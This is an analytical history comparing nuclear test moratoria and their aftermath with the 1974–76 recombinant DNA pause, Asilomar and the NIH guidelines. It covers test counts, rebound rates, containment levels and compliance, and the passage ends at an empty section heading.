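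A larger problem is that test counts ignore yield. The yields in the Department of Energy's list add up to about 48 megatons for the six American tests of 1954. The 18 tests of 1955 released about 0.2 megatons, less than half a percent as much.

The Soviet return was very large by yield. Foster counts 14 shots above a megaton in those 65 days, the largest at 63 megatons (the usual figure today is about 50). Even at the lower figure, that one bomb released more energy than all six American tests of 1954 combined. Testing after 1963 would look much smaller by this measure, since most underground explosions were far smaller than the big atmospheric ones. Neither measure shows what the designers learned. A safety test that releases almost no energy can determine whether crews may handle a weapon normally, and a giant explosion may be mostly a demonstration.

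### Why testing surged in 1961 and 1962

A backlog of untested devices is the simplest explanation for a surge in testing after a halt. It fits the Soviet series of autumn 1961, since the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union tested everything it had in that series. It fits 1962 less well, because the Soviet Union carried out 79 tests that year, 20 more than in 1961, and a backlog already used up cannot have supplied them. Many of the devices tested in 1962 were probably new designs or designs revised with data from the first series.

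The United States had few devices ready to test. In May 1961 Bradbury told the AEC that Los Alamos had five ready and could test them about two weeks apart if it had suitable holes. At the 1962 average of eight American tests a month, five devices would have lasted less than three weeks. In September 1961 Livermore had so few devices ready that it could offer only two for a possible series of balloon shots.

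Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains more of the American surge. In August 1961 a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told Kennedy that the United States had no urgent technical need to resume testing. Kennedy asked its members whether they would still go first if the Soviet Union was not testing secretly and would answer American underground tests with tests in the atmosphere. Panofsky and Bradbury said no, and Foster said yes. Less than a month later, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, the United States was preparing a 15-test programme. Betts wrote that Kennedy's impatience might come from the high rate of Soviet testing.

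There was rivalry on the Soviet side too. At the end of July Khrushchev told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that his scientists wanted to test a 100-megaton bomb. He said he had cheered them up by saying the Americans would resume testing, which would free them to try it. He may have been shifting blame in advance, but the Americans were indeed considering resuming tests, and the Soviet announcement of 30 August cited American preparations and the French tests as part of its justification.

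Both sides also had reason to think they might not be able to test for long. In the same message of 20 September, Betts also suggested that Kennedy was in a hurry because protests at home and abroad might build up within months and force another halt. Ogle thinks Kennedy would have immediately signed a treaty with the Soviet Union at any time between September 1961 and the summer of 1963. A laboratory that thought testing might soon be halted again would want to fire its most important devices first and as soon as it could.

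The number of American tests fell from 96 in 1962 to 47 in 1963, then stayed between 38 and 48 a year for the next three years. A fall would be expected if haste had been important and the reason for hurrying was gone, but the AEC had already planned to slow down. On 1 March 1962 Kenner Hertford, who managed its Albuquerque office, warned that the staff could not keep up the pace, that overtime was excessive and that he feared an industrial accident. He proposed about five explosions a month. Betts agreed that underground testing should settle into a steady state, and said that the budget from July 1962 assumed one shot a week. The average for 1963–66 was 44.5 tests a year, slightly below the one a week that officials had planned for during the surge, more than a year before there was a treaty.

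Soviet testing fell more abruptly, from 79 tests in 1962 to none in 1963. The treaty can't explain this, because the powers signed it only in August and it allowed underground tests. The Soviet Union may have packed its atmospheric tests into 1961 and 1962 because it expected a ban, or it may have finished a planned programme and not yet been ready to test underground. The later figures suggest that it carried out some tests earlier than it otherwise would have, since it tested 41 times in 1963–66, compared with 65 in the four years before the halt.

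Rivalry best explains why both countries tested so much, and the expected ban best explains why they tested so quickly. The backlog mainly helps explain the first two months of Soviet tests. This assessment relies largely on American documents, and Soviet planning papers could change it.

### What the 1963 treaty left legal

The three powers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned all nuclear tests except underground ones whose radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders. It set no limit on the number or yield of underground tests, and did not restrict weapons design or production.

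Underground testing proved more useful than some experts had expected. In September 1961 Bradbury thought that leaks, groundwater and earth tremors would make underground tests much above 100 kilotons somewhere between impractical and impossible. He also doubted that scientists could measure the yields of thermonuclear devices underground. Ogle notes that Bradbury was wrong on both points. Betts estimated that an underground test cost about twice as much as an atmospheric one, but the United States could afford it.

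Until 1958 the United States had tested in separate series with long gaps between them. After it resumed testing on 15 September 1961, it tested in Nevada all year round, according to the Department of Energy. It had carried out 300 tests by the end of 1962 and another 730 between 1963 and 1992. The treaty therefore moved testing underground without ending it, and more than two-thirds of all American tests came after it. The atmosphere still benefited greatly, although France and China continued to test there. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons.

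### Three later halts

The 1961 surge was not typical. The Arms Control Association's yearly counts show different results after later halts by the Soviet Union, France and the United States.

| Country | Tests in the four years before | During the halt | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 21, 19, 25, 27 (1981–84) | 10 in 1985, all before the halt began, and 0 in 1986 | 23, 16, 7, 1 (1987–90) |
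| France | 8, 9, 6, 6 (1988–91) | 0, 0, 0 (1992–94) | 5, 1 (1995–96) |
| United States | 11, 8, 7, 6 (1989–92) | 0 every year since | |

The Soviet Union stopped testing unilaterally in August 1985. It proposed a five-month halt, which the United States rejected, but did not test again until 1987. It carried out 23 tests that year, the same as its annual average for 1981–84, so the rebound ratio was 1. It never made up the 36 tests it had missed. Designers had presumably prepared devices during the halt, as they had from 1958 to 1961, but testing did not surge. Testing declined after 1987, and the last Soviet test was in October 1990.

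This time the United States had kept testing, with 17 tests in 1985 and 14 in 1986, so neither country faced a sudden burst of tests by the other when the Soviet halt ended. The tests also had to take place underground, and each one needed a prepared hole or tunnel. This makes it harder to triple the rate within months than when aircraft can drop bombs over a test range, as the American experience in the autumn of 1961 also suggests.

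France stopped testing after 1991 and resumed for a short final series, with five tests in 1995 and one in January 1996. In September 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. At its earlier rate of about seven tests a year, France would have carried out nearly 22 in the three years it missed. It made up none of them, since even the five tests in 1995 were below the earlier yearly rate. France had good reason to hurry because negotiations on the treaty had begun in 1994, but it seems to have wanted a few particular tests before a permanent stop rather than a return to regular testing. Haste before a ban affects the timing of a country's tests more reliably than their number.

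After a long halt, a deficit in the number of tests can mean little, as the American halt since 1992 shows. The United States carried out 32 tests in its last four years of testing, an average of eight a year. At that rate, it would have carried out another 264 by the end of 2025. But the annual number was falling, and a straight line through those four years reaches zero in the mid-1990s, after about seven more tests. The true deficit must lie between these two figures, but no statistical method can find it because it depends on what Presidents and Congresses would have decided over three decades.

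In this halt, more than in any other, the activity stopped while the capability remained. According to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*, the United States has used supercomputer models and other advanced tools to check its weapons since 1994. It also conducts subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Pentagon and the Energy Department still certify the stockpile each year.

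### How soon the United States could test again

President Clinton extended the halt but also ordered the country to stay able to resume testing. The United States could do so 24 to 36 months after a presidential decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, would carry out the tests. ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication, gives the same range for a full test and six to ten months for a simple one. Drew Walter, a Pentagon official quoted in Defense Daily's *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada*, likewise said a test with few instruments could happen "within months".

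The two estimates reflect the same choice that Betts faced in 1961. A quick test would mainly show that the United States was willing to test, and scientists would learn little from it about why a weapon had worked or failed. Even a quick test would now take far longer than the 14 days it took in 1961. Nevada had then gone less than three years without a nuclear test, and most of its experienced people still worked for the laboratories and contractors. The gap is now more than 30 years, so few such people can remain. *America's Nuclear Test Readiness Posture* finds considerable uncertainty about how quickly, "or even if", the country could resume testing.

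People disagree about whether the United States should be readier to test. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has called for cutting the preparation time to six months. The Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* reports that Marvin Adams, who ran the NNSA's weapons programmes under President Biden, was confident that subcritical experiments and the rest of the existing programme could supply the information the country needed. If he is right, a new test would be a political decision, as some of its supporters accept. In 2020 officials had also discussed testing as a way to put pressure on rivals during arms talks.

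President Trump reopened the dispute in October 2025 by ordering nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said that "with others doing testing I think it's appropriate to do so" (Michigan Public, *Trump says he wants to resume nuclear testing*, 2025), but did not specify what kind of test he meant. Within days Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he did not expect explosive tests (McKenzie, *Trump Order to ‘Start’ Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*, 2025). ExchangeMonitor contrasted Wright's account with a television interview in which Trump said he wanted to test weapons "to see how they work".

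The main objection to renewed American testing is that other countries would follow. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected it to give rivals a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests and China 45, so China would probably learn more from another test than the United States would. The events of 1961 support the claim that one major power's return to testing can quickly bring back another, but they are weaker evidence about who would gain.

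Supporters of testing answer that other countries have already begun. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, repeated to senators the charge that Russia and China had secretly carried out underground nuclear explosions. He put the yield of the Chinese explosions in the hundreds of tons and said the result was an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States. Both governments deny the charge, and some experts have challenged it. The charge could also matter legally. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that a defence bill would let the Pentagon resume underground tests, but the clause it quoted kept the ban in force unless a foreign state tested.

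DiNanno also said the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like. He did not rule out full underground explosions, but said the administration's discussions had not included atmospheric tests. In May 2026 Wright said there was "not a need for explosive testing", but accepted that the President could order it anyway, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wright* (2026).

The United States has meanwhile been trying to get better at detecting other countries' secret nuclear tests. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) reported on 1 October that the country had set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a nuclear test inside a cavity that muffles the tremor. Albert Latter described this method of concealment in 1959, during the first moratorium, and American officials now accuse China of using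 it.

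## What the recombinant DNA pause stopped, 1974–1976

Nuclear weapons were 13 years old when the three powers stopped testing them in 1958. Gene cloning, the copying of recombinant DNA in bacteria, was about 16 months old when its inventors asked their colleagues to hold back part of it. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, dates the first success to March 1973. Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) led the work. Cohen, in *The Manipulation of Genes*, divides the method into four parts:

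1. Cut and join the DNA. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA wherever it meets a particular short sequence and leaves a few unpaired letters at each end. Any two pieces with these "sticky" ends can pair up, and a second enzyme, ligase, seals the join.
2. Attach the foreign DNA to a carrier. The first carrier was a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome. The bacterium copies the foreign piece along with the rest of the ring.
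3. Get the ring into bacteria. Calcium chloride makes the membranes of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, permeable. About one cell in a million takes up a plasmid.
4. Find those cells. The plasmid carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, so the antibiotic kills every cell without it. Each survivor grows into a clone, a colony of identical cells that all contain the foreign DNA.

The first experiment joined two plasmids from *E. coli*. Cohen's laboratory then moved genes into *E. coli* from an unrelated bacterium. By October 1973 Cohen, Boyer and a graduate student, John Morrow, had done the same with frog DNA. The bacteria copied the frog DNA and transcribed it into RNA, the first step in making a gene's product. The papers on these three experiments came out between November 1973 and May 1974, so other laboratories had had access to the published method for only a few months when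 the pause began.

### The laboratory that stopped first

Paul Berg of Stanford had already halted part of his own work. In 1971 his student Janet Mertz planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some laboratory animals, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that a gut bacterium with tumour genes might spread among people, and urged Berg to stop. Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter. When Mertz was asked at a meeting in August 1972 whether she had put her joined molecules into bacteria, she said she had sterilised them instead.

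Berg's restraint didn't slow the field. Yi argues that it gave Cohen and Boyer an opening, because they could clone DNA that didn't come from viruses. They used a joining method that Mertz and Ronald Davis had worked out at Stanford, and they later became the legal inventors of gene cloning. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists who wrote to ask for plasmids were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. In April 1974 he and a small committee agreed to ask everyone to stop.

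### What the letter asked for

Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, signed *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which *Science* printed on 26 July 1974. They defined the two deferred types of experiment precisely:

- Type 1 meant building new plasmids that might give bacteria a toxin or a resistance to antibiotics that the strain did not already have. It also covered new combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
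- Type 2 meant joining DNA from any animal virus, whether or not it caused tumours, to a plasmid or other DNA able to copy itself.

The signatories urged only caution about a third group of experiments, which joined DNA from animal cells to plasmids or bacterial viruses. They said scientists should "carefully weigh" such plans because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. This group included Morrow's frog experiment and unpublished work by three of the signatories, who had already cloned DNA from fruit flies.

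Scientists could follow both of the letter's requests and still do other recombinant DNA work, such as cloning ordinary bacterial genes or DNA from plants or yeast. The signatories also promised only "not to initiate" experiments of the two deferred types, which arguably allowed them to finish any already under way.

AI Impacts and other sources describe the pause as a stop to all recombinant DNA work. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, writes that leading experimenters agreed to suspend their work with recombinant DNA. The National Library of Medicine describes the letter as a request for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research. The scientists who met at Asilomar seven months later were more exact. In their conference statement, they called it a "pause in certain aspects of research" and mentioned the "more limited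 conduct of research" still going on.

The pause therefore stopped only part of the work, and it is hard to say what share. A count of Type 1 and Type 2 experiments would give only a minimum, because some biologists may have put off experiments that were still allowed. A biologist who planned to clone mouse genes in August 1974, for example, might well have waited after 11 prominent colleagues had warned against doing it lightly.

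### Asilomar relaxed some limits and tightened others

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened by ruling out discussion of genetic engineering in humans and of military uses. That left the question of how to do the experiments without letting dangerous organisms escape.

The conference sorted experiments into four levels of risk (minimal, low, moderate and high) and matched each with laboratory precautions. It allowed some of the work that the letter had deferred. Scientists could now join harmless, well-characterised pieces of animal virus DNA to existing plasmids, provided they worked in a moderate-risk laboratory. The conference continued to defer cloning toxin genes. It also deferred cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

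The conference was stricter than the letter about DNA from mammals and birds. Under the letter, biologists only had to think hard before cloning random pieces of it. The conference restricted such cloning to bacteria and carriers that had been shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. Scientists were still building those strains, which the conference expected "in the near future". Biologists who wanted to clone random mammal or bird DNA therefore faced their first real stop in February 1975, the month usually given for the end of the pause. Their one way round it was to clone purified DNA with a known, harmless function, which required only a low-risk laboratory and existing strains.

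The conference's rules were provisional. An NIH advisory committee met straight afterwards and recommended using them until it could write something more detailed.

### Sixteen months to write the guidelines

The committee went through three versions before settling on a text on 5 December 1975. The NIH director, Fredrickson, then insisted on a public hearing, which he recalls many people resented. He held it in February 1976 and issued the guidelines on 23 June. Drafting had taken more than nine of the 16 months since Asilomar, and public review most of the rest.

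The guidelines could have taken twice as long if NIH had completed an environmental study first. Federal law required agencies to publish one for any action likely to have a significant effect on the environment, and NIH knew that opponents might sue if it issued the guidelines before the study. Fredrickson issued them anyway, and NIH didn't finish the study until October 1977. He wrote that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". Opponents in several towns were also threatening to regulate or prohibit the research locally if federal standards did not come soon.

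### Containment from P1 to P4 and EK1 to EK3

The guidelines required two kinds of barrier at once. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory:

- P1 is standard microbiological practice.
- P2 adds a few precautions, such as avoiding procedures that spray fine droplets into the air.
- P3 puts the whole laboratory under lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air flows in rather than out.
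- P4 adds airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out, as in laboratories that handle the most dangerous known germs.

Biological containment relies on organisms that would die if they escaped:

- EK1 means the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, called K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut.
- EK2 means a genetically weakened version, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.
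- EK3 means an EK2 strain that has also passed tests in animals.

Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, expected a typical accident to involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If 1,000 EK2 bacteria escaped each time, one would survive per 100,000 accidents on average. The estimate assumes that the weakened strain would behave outdoors as it did in tests, and EK3 therefore required more tests.

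Suppose a biologist wants to find a particular chicken gene. In a "shotgun" experiment, she cuts up all the bird's DNA, puts the mixed fragments into bacteria and searches the clones. She does not know what else is in the mixture, so the guidelines require P3 and EK2. If she first purifies the fragment she wants to 99% and shows that it contains no harmful genes, she may lower either level by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once she has a thoroughly characterised, harmless clone from the shotgun experiment, she may work with it at P2 and EK1.

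The same experiment with DNA from an adult monkey needed P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. Nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval by January 1977, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do the experiment.

The table compares how the letter, the conference and the guidelines treated five experiments in *E. coli*. The guidelines come from Singer's summary.

| Foreign DNA | Letter, July 1974 | Asilomar, February 1975 | NIH, June 1976 |
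|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | No limit | Minimal-risk laboratory | P1 and EK1 |
| Birds, mixed fragments | Weigh carefully | Moderate-risk laboratory, weakened strain | P3 and EK2 |
| Adult primates, mixed fragments | Weigh carefully | Moderate-risk laboratory, weakened strain | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Animal viruses, uncharacterised | Deferred | Moderate-risk laboratory, weakened strain | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
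| Genes for very potent toxins | Deferred | Deferred | Forbidden |

### How long each kind of experiment waited

Scientists fully deferred the two types of experiment in the letter for seven months, until Asilomar. Many waited much longer because they needed approved strains as well as permission.

NIH first defined an EK2 strain in June 1976, so it could not have certified one earlier. By January 1977 it had certified one weakened strain of *E. coli*, for use with either of two plasmids, and one weakened bacterial virus. A biologist who followed the rules therefore waited between 16 and 23 months after Asilomar for a certified strain to use in the chicken experiment. For uncharacterised animal virus DNA, deferred since July 1974, the wait was between 23 and 30 months, and the work then required a P4 laboratory.

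Some laboratories may have started sooner, in 1975 or early 1976, using their own weakened strains. The Asilomar recommendations called for strains shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory but did not require an official certificate. Any laboratory that started early then had to meet the stricter guidelines. Researchers cloning genes from harmless bacteria never had to stop.

A single figure for the resumption lag would be misleading because the lag depended on the type of DNA. Counted from the Asilomar conference, it could be almost nothing for a well-characterised piece of virus DNA and nearly two years for random chicken DNA. No lag can be measured for the most potent toxin genes, because work on them did not resume in this period.

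### The patent and the company

Scientists spent part of the pause building the weakened strains that the new rules required, which helped make later work possible. Meanwhile, Stanford and Boyer were preparing to make money from the technique.

In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that bacteria might one day make insulin for diabetics. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Cohen signed an invention disclosure on 24 June, a month before the letter appeared. The application deadline was close, and Stanford filed in November 1974 without waiting for the conference.

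The letter did not restrict patents, but the timing was awkward because Cohen and Boyer had asked other scientists to hold back while their universities stood to gain from the same technique. Morrow and Robert Helling, another co-author, refused to sign away their claims to be co-inventors. Two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers told a Stanford administrator that scientists might question the university's motives in filing for a patent while it advised others to "go slow". Berg worried that publicity about the patent could derail the discussion of safety.

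Stanford responded that a patent could make the research safer. In June 1976 Cohen said the university would require companies that licensed the technique to follow the NIH guidelines. This would have filled a gap, since the guidelines could not bind private companies. But Reimers had conceded in 1974 that the main safeguard was scientists' responsible conduct rather than patent rights, and Stanford had a financial reason to present the patent as a safety measure.

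In March 1975, a month after Asilomar, the patent office accepted most of Stanford's claims on the process in an initial decision. According to Yi, this encouraged Boyer to found Genentech with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson in April 1976, two months before the guidelines were issued. The company had raised $100,000 by the middle of the year. Commercial preparation had continued throughout the pause, even for products whose experiments had to wait, including the human insulin that several teams soon competed to make.

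### Whether scientists kept to the pause

Berg (1995) recalled that "the moratorium was universally observed", despite widespread dismay among scientists. The National Library of Medicine uses the same words. Berg organised the pause, so he had reason to remember it as a success. Neither account cites an inspection, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

Still, he may have been right about the first seven months. The field was small, and its leaders supplied many of its materials. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, and scientists who wanted plasmids had to write to the people who had them. These requests gave the signatories some idea of what others were planning and a chance to refuse. NIH offered a precedent. In 1972 Andrew Lewis, a virologist there, wanted to send his hybrid viruses only to laboratories that could handle them safely, and his superiors agreed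 to limit distribution. It is less clear whether the signatories used this power in 1974, but a scientist who ignored the letter would also have found it hard to publish the result without revealing that they had done so.

Fredrickson's remark that agreements were weakening applies to 1976, when scientists had been working under provisional rules for more than a year. It suggests that voluntary restraint was declining by then, but it does not contradict Berg's claim about the original deferral.

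The first well-documented breach came after NIH issued its guidelines. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, began cloning rat insulin DNA with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, mistakenly thinking it was approved. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones, and showed that one contained the insulin sequence, before eventually destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Since this breach of written rules came to light through rumours, the lack of reported breaches in 1974 is only modest evidence that there were none. However, the race for insulin gave scientists a stronger motive to break rules in 1977 than in 1974.

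The original guidelines bound only NIH-supported research (Congressional Research Service, 1982). But by January 1977, four other federal bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department, had said they would apply the rules to the research they funded. Private companies could comply voluntarily. Britain wrote its own guidelines, which Singer judged similar overall, although they prohibited no experiment outright.

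The Soviet weapons programme was further outside the pause. The letter addressed scientists worldwide, but the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, an agency for secret biological weapons work, in April 1974. Zilinskas writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the programme tried to use recombinant DNA to make bacteria and viruses more useful to the military than natural strains.

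That is good evidence of intent, but it doesn't establish that Soviet laboratories carried out any deferred experiment between 1974 and 1976, and they may not yet have been able to. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, altering the genes of known pathogens became the top priority of Biopreparat's institutes in 1984. One aim was to make plague and tularemia resistant to Western antibiotics, which is close to the first type of experiment that Berg and his colleagues had asked the world to defer ten years earlier.

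## How recombinant DNA work grew after the 1976 guidelines

Recombinant DNA research has almost no baseline for measuring a rebound, unlike nuclear testing, which had gone on for years before the nuclear powers stopped. The inventors of the recombinant DNA method had published only three experiments in the 16 months before the Berg letter, or about two a year. A single busy laboratory could soon multiply that rate, so a rebound ratio of 10 or even 50 would mean little except that the technique was new.

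Steep growth would not show that the field had recovered either, because successful new fields usually grow steeply. Suppose a field starts with 4 experiments in its first year and would otherwise double every year, but stops completely for its second year.

| Year | Without a halt | With a one-year halt | Deficit so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 32 |
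| 5 | 64 | 32 | 64 |

By the fifth year this field is running eight times as many experiments as before the halt, which looks like a triumphant return. It is also at half the level it would have reached, with a deficit that doubles every year, which looks like lasting damage. Both descriptions miss the simple fact that everything after the first year happened one year late. If growth multiplies activity by $g$ each year and a halt delays the field by $d$ years, then for as long as the growth lasts

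$$\frac{A_t}{E_t} = g^{-d}$$

With $g = 2$ and $d = 1$, the ratio is one half. Once growth levels off, the yearly shortfall disappears, but nobody makes up the missing experiments. For a young field, it is therefore more useful to estimate the delay, and dates are better evidence of it than counts.

### What the records count

NIH's *Obligations from Appropriations* (1998) lists the money the agency committed each year, which rose 71%, from $2.09 billion in 1975 to $3.57 billion in 1981. US consumer prices rose by nearly the same proportion, so NIH's funding barely grew in real terms. These figures cover every kind of medical research and don't show how much went to recombinant DNA.

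LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of his years as NIH director. Walters describes recombinant DNA research in the late 1970s as rapidly expanding and says most of its money was federal, chiefly from NIH and the National Science Foundation. Because NIH's real budget was almost flat, much of the expansion must have come from biologists switching to the technique from other work.

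The number of experiments registered with NIH is not a reliable measure of growth from 1980 on, because registrations would drop sharply that year and then stop, however much work laboratories were doing. To register an experiment, an institution filed a memorandum of understanding and agreement, which described the experiment and certified that it followed the guidelines. According to *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, NIH exempted about 80% of experiments in January 1980, those that used the K-12 laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and abolished the document altogether in November. From then on, local biosafety committees at each institution mostly kept the records of individual experiments.

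Private research is even harder to count. On 2 June 1976, three weeks before he issued the guidelines, Fredrickson met about 30 representatives of industry. Their companies were clearly doing some recombinant DNA work, but the representatives hesitated to promise to follow the rules, mainly to protect trade secrets. Companies could register projects with NIH voluntarily from the end of 1978, so a later rise in industrial registrations might reflect more research or just more openness about it.

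Published papers avoid some of these problems, but they appear months after the work, and failed experiments seldom get published. Papers are more useful for showing what biologists could do by a given date. In June 1975, four months after Asilomar, one group described fruit-fly DNA it had cloned. In 1976 others reported cloning a rabbit gene sequence and getting yeast genes to work inside *E. coli*. Biologists were learning to do more between the conference and the guidelines, in the kinds of work that the provisional rules allowed.

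### The race for insulin

At the time, diabetics injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, and several laboratories wanted to make the human hormone in bacteria. The group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), led by William Rutter and Howard Goodman, began with rats. The guidelines made rat DNA easier to work with than human DNA, which fell under the stricter rules for primates.

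Axel Ullrich used an uncertified plasmid in this laboratory. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, explains how the mistake happened. In mid-January 1977 NIH's advisory committee provisionally "approved" the plasmid, called pBR322, but nobody could use it until the NIH director had "certified" it. The news travelled by telephone from a meeting in Miami to Herbert Boyer's laboratory and from there to Ullrich, who had been in the United States for six months and did not know that the two words meant different things. His colleague Peter Seeburg made the same mistake with the gene for rat growth hormone. NIH's office for recombinant DNA admitted that it was "desperately understaffed", and it often gave even formal decisions by phone.

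| Date in 1977 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Ullrich begins cloning in pBR322 |
| 4 February | The laboratory learns that the plasmid is not certified |
| 2 March | Ullrich confirms that he has cloned the insulin gene |
| 19 March | He destroys the bacteria, after Rutter consults NIH's deputy director |
| 18 April | NIH certifies a different carrier, and Ullrich clones the gene again |
| 23 May | Rutter and Goodman announce the result |
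| 7 July | NIH certifies pBR322 |

On these dates, the breach and its correction delayed the announcement by less than 12 weeks. Repeating the experiment took five weeks at most, because the group already knew that it worked. The five-week figure is somewhat uncertain, because what the laboratory did after it learned of the breach was among the disputed facts in a later court case over the university's insulin patent. The federal judge ruled against the university and also questioned the findings of two 1977 investigations, by the university and by NIH.

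Waiting for pBR322 would have delayed the work longer. If Ullrich had understood the rules in January, he would have had to wait almost six months, until July, to use the plasmid. According to Cook-Deegan, the carrier he used for the second attempt was technically inferior to pBR322 and less safe, so the rules didn't make the work safer in this case.

A rabbit sequence was cloned in 1976, before the rat insulin gene that Cook-Deegan calls the first cloned mammalian gene. Cloning the rat gene was still a major step, but the bacteria only copied it and did not yet make insulin. In September 1978 Genentech and the City of Hope, a hospital and research centre in California, announced that bacteria had produced human insulin. Their scientists had built the genes for its two protein chains from chemicals. Because these synthetic genes contained no unknown human DNA, the scientists avoided the highest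 level of containment, which mixed fragments of human DNA would have required.

Manufacturing raised a different difficulty, because the guidelines limited cultures to 10 litres unless NIH granted an exemption. Genentech and the drug company Eli Lilly, which was to produce the insulin, voluntarily submitted proposals for NIH's advisory committee to review. The committee had no fermentation expert until January 1981, so it was not well equipped to review them, but Fredrickson believed its reviews helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the insulin in October 1982.

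Insulin's approval came nine and a half years after the first successful cloning and six and a half after the founding of Genentech, which is hard to call slow for a new kind of medicine. But the teams in this race could choose their method, and Genentech won with one that the guidelines barely restricted. The insulin case therefore provides little evidence about how the guidelines affected experiments that had no such alternative.

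### Experiments that came back late

The guidelines most clearly held back experiments with DNA from tumour viruses, which the Berg letter had deferred in July 1974. These experiments usually required a P4 laboratory, and few existed. In the spring of 1977 Time reported that two new ones were almost ready. One was a trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH grounds in Maryland, with sealed cabinets that workers could reach into only through attached gloves. NIH was converting the other from old germ-warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick. It planned to start "worst case" experiments with tumour viruses that summer, three years after the letter.

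The best known of these experiments used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. NIH scientists put its DNA into *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice to see whether the mice would become infected. The mice did not, and the scientists published this result in early 1979, more than four years after the deferral.

The delay mattered beyond virology because the experiment tested the danger that had prompted the pause. The Asilomar rules were strict because nobody had measured the risk, but Fredrickson thought they had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks" by severely limiting experiments. It might have been better to exempt a few risk experiments from the queue, or to build the P4 laboratories for them in 1974.

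Cambridge, Massachusetts, had its own halt. In July 1976 its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, used the DNA dispute against Harvard, an old foe, and warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". At the city council's request, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped research that needed P3 laboratories while a board of eight citizens studied the matter. In February 1977 the council overrode the mayor and allowed the work under an ordinance that Time called only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines. Congress enacted none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s, but the Cambridge ordinance contradicts the National Library of Medicine's broader statement that none became law. Cook-Deegan notes that several other local governments also imposed moratoria.

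The Cambridge halt lasted seven months but probably delayed research by much less. It did not apply to P1 and P2 work, and universities around the country were still building their P3 laboratories. Many P3 experiments also had to wait for NIH to certify a weakened strain of bacteria. A Harvard biologist without a finished laboratory or an approved strain would have had to wait anyway, so adding these overlapping delays together would overstate the time lost.

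Some work was delayed merely on suspicion of a violation. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had served on the committee that drafted the guidelines and openly called the dangers imaginary. After an environmental group found that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, NIH withheld his recombinant DNA grants for five months. The investigators blamed bureaucratic confusion and found that his laboratory had followed the rules throughout.

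### How NIH relaxed the rules

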